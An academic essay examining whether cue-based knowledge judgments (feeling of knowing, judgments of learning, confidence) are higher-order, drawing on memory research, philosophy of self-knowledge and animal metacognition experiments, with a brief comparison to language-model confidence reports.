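# Can a knowledge judgment inferred from cues count as higher-order?

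## Knowledge judgments, cues and the meanings of "higher-order"

A knowledge judgment is a judgment of whether one knows something, will remember it later, or has just answered correctly. A student makes one when she decides she knows a page well enough to stop revising it, and a witness makes one when he says he is fairly sure of a date. These judgments are part of metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own cognition. Much of the experimental work on them suggests that people infer them from cues rather than by inspecting memory directly. A cue is any information the inference is based on, such as how familiar a question sounds or how easily an answer comes to mind.

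Knowing that a knowledge judgment is inferred from cues does not settle whether it is higher-order, which usually means that it is about one of the judge's own cognitive states and not about the world. The question is difficult partly because writers use both "inference" and "higher-order" to mean several different things.

### Three judgments and Hart's procedure

Psychologists mostly study three knowledge judgments. A feeling of knowing is a person's sense or rating, before producing an answer, that they could recall or recognise it. A judgment of learning is a person's prediction, during study, of whether they will remember an item later. Confidence in an answer is about a response the person has already given.

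Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, use slightly narrower definitions, reserving "feeling of knowing" for items that the person cannot currently recall and "judgment of learning" for items that the person can. They also note that the two judgments do not correlate highly, so a finding about one may not apply to the other. Any of these judgments can be inaccurate. In one experiment they describe, students had to study each item until they were sure they would recall it, but they then recalled 49% of the items.

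The feeling of knowing has the longest directly relevant experimental history, and most of it goes back to one procedure. Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, reported two small experiments, with 22 and 16 participants. The participants first tried to answer general-knowledge questions, such as which planet in the solar system is largest. For each question they failed, they predicted whether they would recognise the right answer if they saw it. They then took a multiple-choice test on the same questions (for the planet question, the options were Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter). Recognition is generally easier than recall, so the final test can detect knowledge that the first one missed. Hart found that participants predicted fairly accurately which answers they would recognise.

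Later studies found that accuracy was above chance but far from perfect. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984), in *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning*, had 32 students compare the questions they had missed and worked out a ranking from their choices. The average correlation between that ranking and later recognition was 0.29, on a measure (gamma) that runs from −1 to +1. This means that, between a question whose answer a student later recognised and one whose answer the student did not, the average student had ranked the recognised one higher a little under 65% of the time, leaving ties aside. Chance would give 50%. Some of the shortfall comes from the test rather than the student, since people can sometimes pick the right answer from four options by guessing or by ruling out the other three.

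Even a modest correlation needs explaining. These people could not produce the answer, and yet they had some idea of whether it was there.

### Direct access and inference from cues

Hart's explanation was a memory monitor, which detects whether the answer is in memory even when retrieval fails. This is a form of direct access, which means reading a memory or other state itself instead of inferring it from something correlated with it. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares the idea to a computer's file directory, which lists every file on the disk, so a user can check whether a file exists without opening it.

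A more quantitative version uses two thresholds. Let *s* be the strength of the association between the question "What is the capital of Australia?" and the answer "Canberra". Let *R* be the strength that recall requires and *F* the strength that a feeling of knowing requires, with *F* < *R*. Then:

- if *s* > *R*, the person recalls "Canberra";
- if *F* < *s* < *R*, the person fails to recall it but feels that he or she knows it;
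- if *s* < *F*, the person fails to recall it and feels that he or she does not know it.

On this model, the feeling is accurate because it and the later recognition both depend on *s*. But as Nelson and colleagues point out, nobody can measure *s* directly, which makes the model hard to test.

The alternative is that people cannot detect the answer itself and must infer from other information whether they are likely to know it. Someone who cannot recall Australia's capital may infer that they know it because they remember a geography class in which everyone learned the capitals of the major countries. Someone asked whether they know the President's telephone number can say "no" at once because they have never come across it. Koriat's experiments are important evidence for this view because wrong fragments of an answer raised the feeling of knowing much as right ones did.

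The border between the two accounts isn't perfectly sharp. Suppose a person recalls only that the capital begins with C. Nelson and colleagues list partial recall among the direct-access mechanisms, presumably because the fragment is part of the answer. Koriat counts it as a cue, because the person cannot tell a right fragment from a wrong one that came from elsewhere. Given the definition of direct access above, Koriat's classification seems better, because the letter C is evidence that the person knows the name, but the letter could have come to mind even if they didn't.

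"Inference" covers at least three processes. One is conscious reasoning. In a later chapter, also titled *Metamemory*, Koriat gives the example of deciding that he should know the name of a film's leading actress because he can picture her face and remembers whom she married. He compares this to predicting whether there will be a parking place near the office, and suggests calling the result a "judgment of knowing" rather than a "feeling of knowing".

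Unconscious inference feels different. The question sounds familiar, or bits of information come to mind quickly, and the person simply feels that she knows. She can't report any premise or step of reasoning. Koriat (2000) distinguishes the two kinds of judgment as information-based and experience-based, and uses "noetic feeling" for the conscious experience of knowing. The same cue can work either way. A person may consider her expertise in geography and conclude that she probably knows the capital, or the familiarity of the question may raise her feeling of knowing without her considering anything.

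A learned statistical mapping is a rule, shaped by feedback, that converts the value of a cue into an estimate. Nagel (2014) describes an example in *The Meanings of Metacognition*. People tend to rate trivia statements as truer when the colours on the screen make them easy to read. Christian Unkelbach briefly trained participants with feedback indicating that the high-contrast statements were false, and afterwards they treated ease of processing as a sign of falsity. The reversal carried over to black-on-white statements, some of which were easier to process only because they had flashed up earlier. The participants had therefore learned something about ease in general, not just about colour.

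A mapping of this kind may well implement an unconscious inference, but calling it a mapping and calling it an inference imply different things. A formula that predicts accuracy from response time has no premises and requires no concept of knowledge, whereas conscious reasoning that ends in "so I probably know it" plainly uses that concept. Showing that people's ratings follow a learned mapping therefore doesn't settle whether they conclude anything about their own minds. Nagel thinks the mapping works through people's beliefs about their own mental states. On her view, people take the ease of a statement as a sign that they are remembering it.

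### Four senses of "higher-order"

A judgment might count as higher-order because of its content (it is about a cognitive state), its source (it comes from reading that state directly), its function (it regulates cognition) or its computation (it depends on a signal separate from the one that produced the answer). Nagel traces part of the disagreement to the prefix "meta", which can mean "about" or "above" ordinary cognition. The first sense corresponds to content, while the second suggests function and perhaps computation.

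Inference from cues bears most obviously on the source of a judgment. If a person infers that she has the answer in memory, she has not read that fact directly from the memory, and in this sense her judgment is not higher-order. But she might have direct access to a different fact about her own thinking, such as how easily an answer came, and infer everything else from that. She might also lack direct access to that ease. Nagel cites the psychologist Nate Kornell's observation that anyone watching can see some cues to certainty, such as a slow response or wavering between options.

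Content is another matter. A doctor who infers an infection from a fever has made a judgment about the infection, though she has seen only the fever. At least one current account of higher-order representation has the same structure. Peters and Azimi Asrari (2025), in *How brains build higher order representations of uncertainty*, define a higher-order representation by what it is about, namely a first-order representation, which is in turn about the world. They then propose that the brain arrives at such representations by estimation. If *u* is the uncertainty in a perception and *e* is a noisy current estimate of it, the proposal is that

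p(*u* | *e*) ∝ p(*e* | *u*) × p(*u*),

where p(*u*) is what the system has learned to expect about its uncertainty in such conditions. A person looking at something in the corner of the eye, for example, would combine a momentary estimate of how unreliable the perception is with an expectation about how unreliable peripheral vision usually is. Nothing in this is direct, and yet the result is higher-order by definition. That makes inference and higher-order content compatible. It doesn't establish that any particular rating has such content, and there are plenty of inferences from cues that end in a judgment about the world. Nagel's comparison is a cat that has learned what the sound of the can opener means. What the cat expects is food.

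For function, the standard framework is that of Nelson and Narens, who divide cognition into an object-level, which does the remembering, and a meta-level. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the meta-level and control is the flow back down, rather like the two ends of a telephone handset. A judgment is higher-order in this sense if it plays its part in that loop, by starting a search of memory, say, or by ending one. Cue-based judgments appear to do this perfectly well. In the 1984 experiments, the time that students spent on a question before giving up went with their feeling of knowing, and not reliably with whether they later recognised the answer. (The link was substantial when they gave no answer and absent when they gave a wrong one.)

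Koriat and Morris Goldsmith found a stronger effect when money was at stake. They offered students one shekel for each correct answer, took one away for each wrong answer, and let some of them skip questions. The correlation between confidence in an answer and willingness to volunteer it was 0.97 for recall and 0.93 for recognition. The students relied on their confidence just as heavily on questions where it barely predicted whether they were right, and they would have lost a good deal of money if the experimenters had collected their losses. If a judgment can guide behaviour even when it is inaccurate, it can hardly need direct access to do so. However, Nelson and Narens also assume that the meta-level contains a model of the object-level, which may mean that a judgment's content matters after all. Whether regulation requires such a model is disputed.

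The computational sense concerns the relation between the judgment and the process that produces the answer. Hart's monitor was independent of retrieval, so it could register that "Canberra" was in memory while retrieval was stuck on "Sydney". On Koriat's account, people infer the feeling of knowing from cues produced by the attempt to retrieve the answer, so the feeling goes wrong when retrieval does. But an inferred feeling of knowing doesn't have to depend on retrieval. The psychologist Lynne Reder proposed that people infer a fast feeling of knowing from the familiarity of the question, before they have retrieved anything.

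A system can also be sensitive to its own reliability without any separate evaluation. Nagel's example is that people rely more on touch and hearing and less on sight as darkness falls. On the account she reports, a noisy visual signal spreads over more neurons and so automatically counts for less when the senses are combined, without a further process to assess how good the signal is. A separate signal would not guarantee higher-order content either, because a second process could independently estimate whether Canberra is the capital and its estimate would still be about Australia.

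### The capital of Australia

Suppose that someone asks a person for the capital of Australia and the person replies, "I'm 80% sure I know it." Suppose too that the reply rests on a cue, the familiarity of the question. There are at least three things that the judgment behind those words might represent:

1. The question is familiar.
2. The capital of Australia is Canberra, with probability 0.8.
3. I have the answer in memory.

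The "80%" means something different in each claim. In the claim about Canberra, it is the probability of a fact about Australia. In the claim about memory, it is how sure the person is of a fact about himself. In the claim about familiarity, it could be just a way of reporting how strong the familiarity is.

One of the claims can also be true when another is false. A person who heard the question at a quiz last night but missed the answer may find the question very familiar and have no answer in memory to retrieve. Another person has Sydney in mind and is just as sure of knowing the answer, but gives Canberra a probability nowhere near 0.8. All three claims could still arise from the same cue, so to find out which one a person has made, we need to test what the judgment is about, not just whether he relied on familiarity.

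The same question arises when a language model gives the same reply. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, then selects one. It produces "80%" in this way too, after training has adjusted its parameters to make some statements of confidence more probable than others in a given context.

The same candidate contents apply here, with small changes. The model's reply might reflect only that the question resembles text common in its training data. It might express a probability of 0.8 that the capital is Canberra. Or it might represent the model's own state, namely that its parameters encode the answer and that it would produce the answer if asked. The stated 80% need not match the probability that the model assigns to the token "Canberra" when it answers, which is a different quantity.

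## The view that self-knowledge must be direct

One view is that a higher-order judgment needs direct contact with the state it is about. Suppose a person judges that she knows the capital of Australia because the question sounds familiar. If she forgets the name "Canberra" overnight but the question still sounds just as familiar, she will make the same judgment in the morning. One might well argue that a judgment so insensitive to the state of her memory can't be about her memory, and that she has only guessed about herself as she might guess about a stranger.

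Everyday experience makes the view attractive. Koriat (1995) points out that people with a name on the tip of the tongue can follow it as it emerges into consciousness, and can generally recognize it as the right one when it arrives. It is easy to imagine that they were dimly aware of the name all along.

### Reading the strength of a memory

Hart's monitor and the two-threshold model concern answers that a person has failed to recall, but the same idea gives a simple account of judgments of learning. In a typical experiment, participants study pairs of words and, after each pair, rate how likely they are to recall the second word when they see the first on a later test. Koriat (1997), in *Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study*, sets out the direct-access explanation of these ratings before arguing for his own. On this explanation, studying a pair leaves a memory trace, and participants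 read the strength of that trace. He quotes Cohen, Sandler and Keglevich, who say that people detect the differences in strength between items and transform them into ratings.

Let *s* be the strength of the trace when the person makes the judgment. Then, roughly,

rating = *f*(*s*) and probability of recall = *g*(*s*),

where both functions increase with *s*. As in the two-threshold model, the judgment is accurate because it and later performance both depend on *s*. The account also implies that study time or repetition can affect the rating only by affecting *s*, so whatever helps memory by strengthening the trace should raise the rating too.

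Koriat acknowledges that a weak correlation between ratings and recall wouldn't refute the account, because recall may depend on more than the strength of the trace at the time of the rating. Ratings that moved in the opposite direction from recall would be much harder to explain, and he cites an experiment in which this happened. On his own view, the accuracy of ratings depends on how well the cues happen to predict the test, so it isn't guaranteed.

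Even the direct-access account includes a step that looks like inference. Someone who could read the strength of a memory trace directly would still have to convert it into a probability of recall on next week's test. People presumably learn the function *f* that does this from experience of how well things of a given strength get recalled. So if any inferential step disqualified a judgment, judgments of learning would be disqualified even if people had perfect access to their memory traces. A defender of directness should probably allow inference, as long as it starts from the state itself and not from something correlated with it.

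### Inner sense and immediacy

The philosophical theory closest to the trace-strength account is inner-sense theory, whose best-known defenders are David Armstrong and William Lycan. It aims to explain what makes a mental state conscious. Like all higher-order theories, it starts from the thought that a state is conscious only if the person is suitably aware of being in it (Rosenthal and Weisberg 2008, *Higher-order theories of consciousness*). Inner-sense theorists take this awareness to be a kind of inward perception. Lycan attributes it to attention mechanisms directed at the person's own mental states. Eric Schwitzgebel observes in *Introspection, What?* that these philosophers typically have in mind a fairly simple detector or a family of them.

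Critics doubt that awareness of our own minds is like perception. Seeing a tomato involves a visual quality of redness, but there seem to be no further qualities by which we perceive our own thoughts. Lycan accepts this and points to other similarities, such as our voluntary control over what we attend to in our minds. Rosenthal and Weisberg reply that we have just as much control over what we think about, so this control is no reason to model such awareness on perception rather than thought.

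Even if inner-sense theory is true, inferred knowledge judgments could still be higher-order. The philosopher Kati Balog (2000) makes this point in *Comments on David Rosenthal's "Consciousness, Content, and Metacognitive Judgments"*, a commentary on the leading defender of a rival theory. According to Balog, an inner-sense theorist can say that we sense our conscious thoughts and merely have thoughts about our unconscious ones. If I judge that I know the capital of Hungary but can't recall its name, I have a higher-order thought about knowledge that I am not sensing.

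Inner-sense theory does present self-knowledge as immediate. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, describe immediacy and privileged access as the hallmarks of introspection on many orthodox accounts. But "immediate" can mean two different things. Seminar notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2015) distinguish self-knowledge whose basis is unknown from self-knowledge that has no basis, meaning that there is no method by which the person knows. People often can't say how they know what they think. It would take a further argument to show that they use no method, because they could be unconsciously inferring what they think from cues.

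### Do correlates, shared methods and errors disqualify a judgment?

The objection with which this section began can be turned into an argument about correlates:

1. When a person infers that she knows something, her judgment rests only on things that correlate with her knowledge.
2. A judgment is about a state only if it rests on that state itself.
3. So her judgment is not about her knowledge.

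Premise 2 is too strong, because it implies that a doctor who infers an infection from a fever has made no judgment about the infection. Likewise, a judgment of learning is about a test that hasn't happened yet, so it can't rest on the result. Balog considers a hypothesis from Nelson and Narens that people make feeling-of-knowing judgments using only what they consciously remember about an item, together with some rules. She says that if this is right, there may be no direct causal connection between the knowledge and the judgment, but she still regards such judgments as higher-order thoughts "on anybody's account". She asserts this more than she argues for it, and she assumes that the judgment has the content "I know this". But her view shows that one can give up direct contact completely and see no threat to higher-order content.

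A better defence of premise 2 appeals to a theory of content. Perhaps a state represents whatever it reliably varies with. The woman's judgment varied with the familiarity of the question rather than with her memory when the two diverged, so on this theory it represents familiarity. Unlike the complaint that the judgment was inferred, this would be an argument about content. But this simple version of the theory gives the wrong result in other cases. The visual system estimates depth partly from shading, so a skilful painter can make a flat wall look curved. The viewer's perception varies with the shading, but it represents the wall's shape, which is what the viewer gets wrong. Knowing which cue produced a knowledge judgment is therefore not enough to tell whether the judgment resembles this case.

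Another argument turns on who could have made the judgment:

1. Anyone who had the same cues could reach the same judgment by the same method.
2. A higher-order judgment requires a method that works only for one's own mind.
3. So a judgment inferred from cues is not higher-order.

Some evidence supports premise 1. In several studies that Koriat cites, one participant's judgments of learning moderately predicted another participant's memory, possibly because the same items are hard for everyone. It doesn't follow that an outsider could have access to all the relevant cues. Other people can usually only estimate how easily a name came to me, for example.

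Premise 2 rests on a confusion between being higher-order and being introspective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as a condition on introspection that it yields knowledge only of one's own mind. If we accept that condition, a method that works in a similar way for other minds is not introspective. But suppose that Ben watches Anna's face during a quiz and concludes that she knows the answer, and that Anna, watching a recording of herself, concludes the same thing in the same way. Both judgments are about Anna's knowledge, so Anna's is about her own cognitive state even though she used the same method as Ben.

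Whether an inferred judgment counts as introspection depends on how introspection is defined. Comșa and Shanahan don't require immediacy, only that a report accurately describe an internal state and that the state help cause the report. They therefore count it as minimal introspection when a language model correctly infers from its own text how much randomness there is in its choice of words.

A third argument starts from mistakes:

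1. An inferred judgment goes wrong whenever the cues mislead.
2. A judgment about one's own state can't go wrong in that way.
3. So an inferred judgment is not about one's own state.

This view might appeal to someone who believes that introspection is infallible, but one can accept immediacy without infallibility. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the two as separate ways introspection might be special. Armstrong rejected infallibility. *Introspection and Distinctness* recounts his argument that an introspective belief is distinct from the state it is about. If the two are distinct, one can presumably occur without the other, and a self-scanner can malfunction like any other scanner. Rosenthal (2026), in *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, illustrates such a mismatch with change blindness, in which people fail to notice a large change in something they are looking at. A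 person may be aware of seeing the object as it was before the change, although there is decisive evidence that her visual system has registered the new version.

The argument from mistakes may even count against its own conclusion. If someone with no memory of the capital of Australia judges "I have the answer in memory", her judgment is false because the answer is not in her memory. A judgment only about the familiarity of the question would have been true. So anyone who calls her feeling of knowing an illusion has already assumed that it was about her knowledge.

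### Rosenthal's condition

Rosenthal gives immediacy a more exact role. On his theory, a mental state *M* is conscious when the person has a thought with these features:

- its content is that she herself is in *M*;
- she has it at the same time as *M*;
- it is an assertion, as opposed to a doubt or a question;
- it does not seem to her to rest on an inference.

The last feature is Rosenthal's non-inferential condition. Calabi (2016), in *"Ancona?" Aha! that's her name! Tip-of-the-tongue experiences*, illustrates it with a desire for chocolate. A friend tells me that I want some chocolate, and I believe it on trust. I am now aware of the desire, but it isn't conscious, because I know that my belief depends on what the friend told me. Calabi quotes Rosenthal as writing, "It is only apparent aetiology that counts", where aetiology means the causal history of the thought. An inference may produce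 the thought, provided that the person isn't conscious of making it.

Rosenthal's condition does not settle whether a thought is higher-order. If I believe that I want chocolate because a friend told me so, my belief is still about one of my mental states, although it does not make the desire conscious. Someone who cites Rosenthal to show that inferred judgments are not higher-order has mistaken a condition on conscious states for a condition on thoughts about mental states.

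Koriat (2000) describes feelings of knowing that come from unconscious heuristics. For example, the familiarity of a question can lead a person to think "I know that" without her noticing its influence. It does not seem to her that she has inferred anything, so the thought meets the non-inferential condition. If its content is that she has the answer in memory, it is a higher-order thought of the kind Rosenthal describes, even though an inference led to it.

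In an example from Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2000), a person asked whether she knows an acquaintance's name may answer from a gut feeling or by conscious deduction. Only the gut feeling meets Rosenthal's condition. But both can lead to the thought "I know her name", so the condition can't be what makes one higher-order and the other not.

The thought can meet the condition without making the memory of Canberra conscious, because on Rosenthal's view, as Balog reports it, a state is conscious only if the person is aware of it in respect of its content. When a name is on the tip of someone's tongue, she is aware of a state only as the one that carries the name, and not of what the name is. The thought can occur even if the feeling is an illusion and there is no such state, since Rosenthal allows people to be conscious of themselves as being in states that they are not in.

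One of the two difficulties Calabi raises involves someone trying to remember a surname. She recalls that it begins with A and that its bearer is an Italian Jew, reflects that Italian Jews often have the names of cities, and runs through "Asti, Ascoli, Arezzo" before exclaiming that she knows it. She seems to infer consciously that she must know the name, because she probably wouldn't have these clues otherwise. Yet it is implausible to deny that the name is on the tip of her tongue. This is a good reason to drop the non-inferential condition from an account of tip-of-the-tongue states, and further reason to doubt that inference disqualifies a knowledge judgment from being higher-order.

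The other difficulty is more serious for the claim that feelings of knowing are higher-order. A listener tries and fails to say the Xhosa word for a beetle from a Miriam Makeba song. She doesn't believe that she knows the word, but when someone else says it, she recognises it as the one she was trying to say. Calabi concludes that the experience doesn't always include a belief about one's own knowledge. One could reply that the listener knew the word and merely couldn't pronounce it, which would make the example a little unusual. But if Calabi is right, some feelings of knowing may not be judgments at all, and the fact that they seem immediate wouldn't help the claim.

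In recent work, Rosenthal also warns against conflating his theory with metacognition. He calls the awareness that makes states conscious "plainly different from metacognition", because a person can be aware of a state without being able to assess it, and can monitor states of which she is wholly unaware. His example is someone who has stopped thinking about a problem when the solution suddenly occurs to her. He infers that she went on thinking unconsciously and monitored the steps for relevance. So monitoring does not require meeting his condition either.

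### Byrne and Cassam on inferred self-knowledge

Some philosophers go further and hold that self-knowledge itself comes from inference. Alex Byrne's version begins with the world. To find out whether I believe that whales are mammals, I ask myself whether whales are mammals, and then reason:

1. Whales are mammals.
2. So, I believe that whales are mammals.

According to a review of Peter Carruthers's *The Opacity of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the inference from a claim about whales to the conclusion that I believe it looks mad. Facts about whales are no evidence about what I believe. Unusually, though, the conclusion will be true even if the premise is false, because I can't reason from the premise unless I believe it. A person who wrongly thinks that whales are fish can still learn in this way that she believes it.

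Carruthers thinks that people know their own beliefs only by interpreting themselves. He objects that some faculty would have to detect the belief before the inference could start, which would bring back inner sense. The review replies that reasoning in general needs no such detector. When I infer from "it's raining" that the grass is wet, I use my belief about the rain without first having to discover that I have it. This seems right, and if so, Byrne's account doesn't need an inner sense.

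Byrne accepts that self-knowledge involves inference, but he keeps much of what made immediacy attractive. On his account, I don't need to observe my behaviour or rely on any evidence about myself. I also can't use the method on anyone else, since "whales are mammals, so Ben believes that whales are mammals" is a bad inference with no compensating virtue. But the method doesn't obviously extend to feelings of knowing. A person who has already thought of Canberra can reason from "the capital is Canberra" to "I believe that it is Canberra", but someone who can't yet recall the name has no premise to start from.

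Quassim Cassam's inferentialism fits that person better. He holds that people often acquire ordinary self-knowledge by inference from evidence. For example, someone might infer that she wants to leave her job from the relief she feels whenever a meeting is cancelled. This evidence is about herself, as it is when she infers that she knows a name from a fragment of it or a sense of familiarity. On this view, self-knowledge may only seem immediate, because she draws the inference without noticing, and it won't seem immediate when she has to work it out.

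## The view that cue-based judgments are first-order heuristics

Cassam holds that someone who infers from a sense of familiarity that she knows a name has learned something about herself. On a more deflationary view, the familiarity affects what she does, but she need not draw any conclusion about her own mind. She may just keep trying when a question is familiar and give up when it isn't, much as people can slow down on ice without thinking about their sense of balance.

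On this view, what looks like self-monitoring comes from a first-order heuristic, a rule of thumb about only the world and the task. Its best-known defender is the philosopher Peter Carruthers. In *Comparative Metacognition*, Carruthers and Williams (2019) classify thoughts as higher-order by their content, so "I am uncertain whether the left-hand line is longer" is higher-order and "the left-hand line is longer" is not. They see no reason to add thoughts about uncertainty if thoughts about lines, held with more or less confidence, are enough to explain what someone does.

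The debate has mostly been about animals. An animal can't say that it is unsure, so experimenters have to give it a task instead.

### Declining a difficult test

J. David Smith and colleagues published the first such study in 1995, with a bottlenosed dolphin. As Hampton (2009) describes it in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, the dolphin learned to press a left paddle when it heard a tone of 2100 Hz and a right paddle for any lower tone, down to 1200 Hz. Its accuracy fell as the lower tones approached 2100 Hz. The experimenters then added a third paddle, which replaced the current trial with an easy one. The dolphin rarely pressed it after very low tones and pressed it more often as the tones approached 2100 Hz.

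The dolphin could have used the third paddle without knowing that it was unsure. The difficult tones, just below 2100 Hz, had also earned it less food, so it could have learned to press the third paddle for those tones in the same way it had learned to press the right paddle for low ones. Hampton mentions another possibility, which he calls response competition. All three paddles were available at once, and animals tend to respond more slowly when they are about to make a mistake. The dolphin might have pressed the third paddle on difficult trials because it was slow to press either of the others.

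The third paddle also led to an easy trial, and so usually to food. Smith, Beran and colleagues (2008) later confirmed with formal models that rewarding the uncertainty response directly in this way makes simpler explanations harder to rule out.

Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, had already reported an experiment that avoids several of these problems. Two monkeys each saw an image on a screen, and the test was to pick it out from a set of images after a delay. On two-thirds of the trials, the monkey could choose at the end of the delay to take the test or to decline it for a guaranteed but less preferred food. On the rest, it had to take the test. The monkeys chose before the set of images appeared, so they couldn't be reacting to how hard the test looked or to their own hesitation over it.

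The compulsory tests are there for comparison. A hypothetical monkey that remembered the image on 60% of trials and otherwise guessed among four options would be right on 70% of compulsory tests (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25). If it declined tests at random, it would also be right on 70% of the tests it chose to take, but if it declined exactly when it had forgotten the image, it would be right on all of them. Hampton's monkeys were more often correct on the tests they chose than on those they had to take, a result that *Towards a comparative science of emotion* discusses as a possible marker of consciousness in animals. They also declined more tests after long delays, when their memory was worse, according to *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole*, a paper on information seeking in an Arctic fox.

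### Carruthers's explanations

In 2008, Carruthers argued that results like these have a purely first-order explanation. It assumes only that beliefs and desires come in different strengths. Suppose that a macaque has to classify a box of dots as dense or sparse. A correct response earns food, an incorrect one brings a short time-out, and a third symbol moves the macaque on to the next trial. When the box is close to the borderline, the explanation runs roughly as follows:

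1. The macaque has a weak belief that the box is dense and an equally weak belief that it is sparse.
2. It wants food, wants to avoid a time-out, and has learned which key goes with which kind of box.
3. Each belief combines with these desires to produce an inclination to press one of the keys. The weaker the belief, the weaker the inclination.
4. The two inclinations are therefore nearly equal in strength.
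5. A gatekeeping mechanism prevents the macaque from acting on whichever inclination happens to be stronger at that moment. It does something else instead, such as looking again or pressing the third symbol.

Every belief in this explanation is about the box or the keys. The macaque presses the third symbol because it is uncertain, but it doesn't need to believe that it is uncertain.

Carruthers and Brendan Ritchie gave a different version in 2012, which relies on affect (roughly, how good or bad something feels) and not on a gatekeeper. As Carruthers summarises it in *Two Concepts of Metacognition* (2014), the macaque rehearses pressing the "dense" key in working memory. Given what it has learned about the task, it appraises this action as unlikely to succeed, which produces a negative feeling that makes pressing the key seem like a bad idea. Pressing "sparse" seems no better, so the macaque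 presses the third symbol, which looks good by comparison. The feeling is about an action and not about the macaque's own mind, just as a fear of snakes is about snakes.

Smith and colleagues found that monkeys make fewer good uncertainty responses when another task takes up their attention. This version explains that finding, because rehearsing an action also takes attention. The version also fits results with capuchins, which at first did not use the opt-out symbol sensibly. Researchers took this to show that capuchins lack the metacognition that macaques have. Carruthers and Ritchie suggested that capuchins may just be less sensitive to risk. A later experiment supported their suggestion, since capuchins did start to opt out on difficult trials when they had to choose among six items instead of two.

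A simple calculation shows why the number of items could matter. Let a reward be worth *R*, let a time-out cost *T*, and let opting out be worth nothing. If *p* is the probability that the animal's best response is correct, responding is worth

*pR* − (1 − *p*)*T*,

which is greater than zero when *p* > *T*/(*R* + *T*). With two items, even a pure guess has *p* = 0.5, so an animal that dislikes time-outs less than it likes food should never opt out. With six items, a guess has *p* = 1/6, and the animal should opt out rather than guess as long as a time-out is more than a fifth as bad as the food is good.

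But the experiment doesn't show whether capuchins represent their own uncertainty, because a capuchin that was fully aware of being unsure would also have more reason to opt out when guesses were rarely rewarded. The result does undermine the earlier inference that capuchins lack metacognition, which was based on their failure to opt out.

Hampton's memory test needs a slightly different explanation because the monkey has no borderline stimulus in front of it. Carruthers proposes that the monkey follows the rule "Take the test only if X was on the screen initially", with a memory image supplying the X. If the image has faded or disappeared, the monkey has nothing suitable to fill in for X, so it declines the test. Carruthers and Williams say that this requires the monkey to have a memory, but not to monitor it.

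The same analysis applies to experiments in which monkeys bet on answers they have already given. In one by Kornell, Son and Terrace, monkeys saw six pictures, then had to find the one that reappeared in a set of nine. After touching a picture, they chose between a risky icon, which paid a large reward if they were right and nothing if they were wrong, and a safe icon, which always paid a small reward. They chose the risky icon more often when they had been right. If the large reward is worth *L* and the small one *S*, the risky icon is the better bet whenever *p* > *S*/*L*, where *p* can simply be the probability that the picture the monkey touched was one of the six. That probability is about the picture rather than the monkey's memory, even though the betting closely resembles a person's confidence in an answer.

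### Le Pelley's learning model

Carruthers attributes beliefs, desires and plans to the monkeys. A more radical deflationary account would leave out most of these. In *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals*, Le Pelley (2012) argues that simple reinforcement learning can explain the uncertainty responses. In this kind of learning, an animal's experience of reward gradually changes its tendency to respond in a given way to a given stimulus.

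The general idea is easy to illustrate. Let *V* be the learned value of making a particular response to a particular stimulus. In a standard model, each outcome *r* changes it by the rule

*V* ← *V* + α(*r* − *V*),

where α sets the speed of learning. Over many trials, *V* settles near the average outcome. Suppose that food counts as +1, a time-out as −2 and opting out as 0. If an animal classifies an easy box correctly 95% of the time, the value of the correct key for that box approaches 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85. If it does so only 55% of the time for a difficult box, the value approaches 0.55 − 0.90 = −0.35, which is worse than opting out. The animal will come to opt out on difficult boxes without representing its chance of being right, let alone its uncertainty.

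Le Pelley challenged an experiment designed to rule out this kind of explanation. In *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals*, Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues (2010) gave humans and monkeys feedback only at the end of each block of trials, and in a rearranged order, so that rewards and time-outs did not directly follow the responses that earned them. Both species still declined the most difficult trials. The researchers suggested that the monkeys might be monitoring their own decisions, though not necessarily with full self-awareness.

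Le Pelley replied that a simple learning model behaves in the same way. If the rewards at the end of a block slightly strengthen every response in that block, responses that are usually correct will tend to gain more strength over many blocks than responses that are usually wrong. Delaying the feedback makes learning slower and noisier, but still possible. So the experiment doesn't establish that the monkeys were monitoring anything. It doesn't establish Le Pelley's explanation either, since a model can reproduce an animal's choices through a different process.

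Carruthers rejects explanations that rely only on association. He agrees with Smith and colleagues that the animals show flexible, controlled decision-making, and disagrees only about whether they represent their own minds when making these decisions. Much of the evidence against purely associative explanations is therefore not evidence against his own deflationary view.

### New tasks and absent stimuli

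If monkeys had merely learned which stimuli to avoid, they should stop choosing well when the stimuli change. Templer and Hampton (2011), in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, changed the task several times and found that six monkeys continued to decline tests selectively. Brown, Templer and Hampton (2016), in *An assessment of domain-general metacognitive responding in rhesus monkeys*, started with a perceptual task, in which monkeys declined difficult tests more often than easy ones, and then gave them a series of new tasks. According to *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, a 2024 review, monkeys in these and similar studies tended to decline memory tests after longer intervals or when they had not seen an image to remember.

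Some of these findings could still be explained by what Hampton calls public cues, which any observer could use. An observer with a stopwatch could predict that a monkey will do badly after a long delay, and a monkey might notice that the screen has stayed blank. But the length of the delay can't explain why monkeys that could decline the test continued to do well even after long delays. Something must have distinguished the trials on which they remembered from equally long trials on which they had forgotten. Hampton acknowledges that this could have been a distracting noise or itch, which the monkey learned to treat as a reason to decline. That seems a rather strained explanation of the whole pattern, and in 2019 Hampton concluded that some monkey metacognition appears to rest on introspection of private mental states.

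The experiments with absent stimuli are good evidence against explanations that appeal only to what is on the screen, and transfer to new tasks is good evidence against learned aversions to particular stimuli. Neither result is much of a problem for Carruthers. A monkey that holds back whenever success seems unlikely can do so in a new task as easily as in an old one, and Carruthers's rule for memory tests is supposed to work after the image has left the screen. The cue in that rule is private, since nobody else can see whether the monkey has a memory image, but it can still lead to a judgment about a picture.

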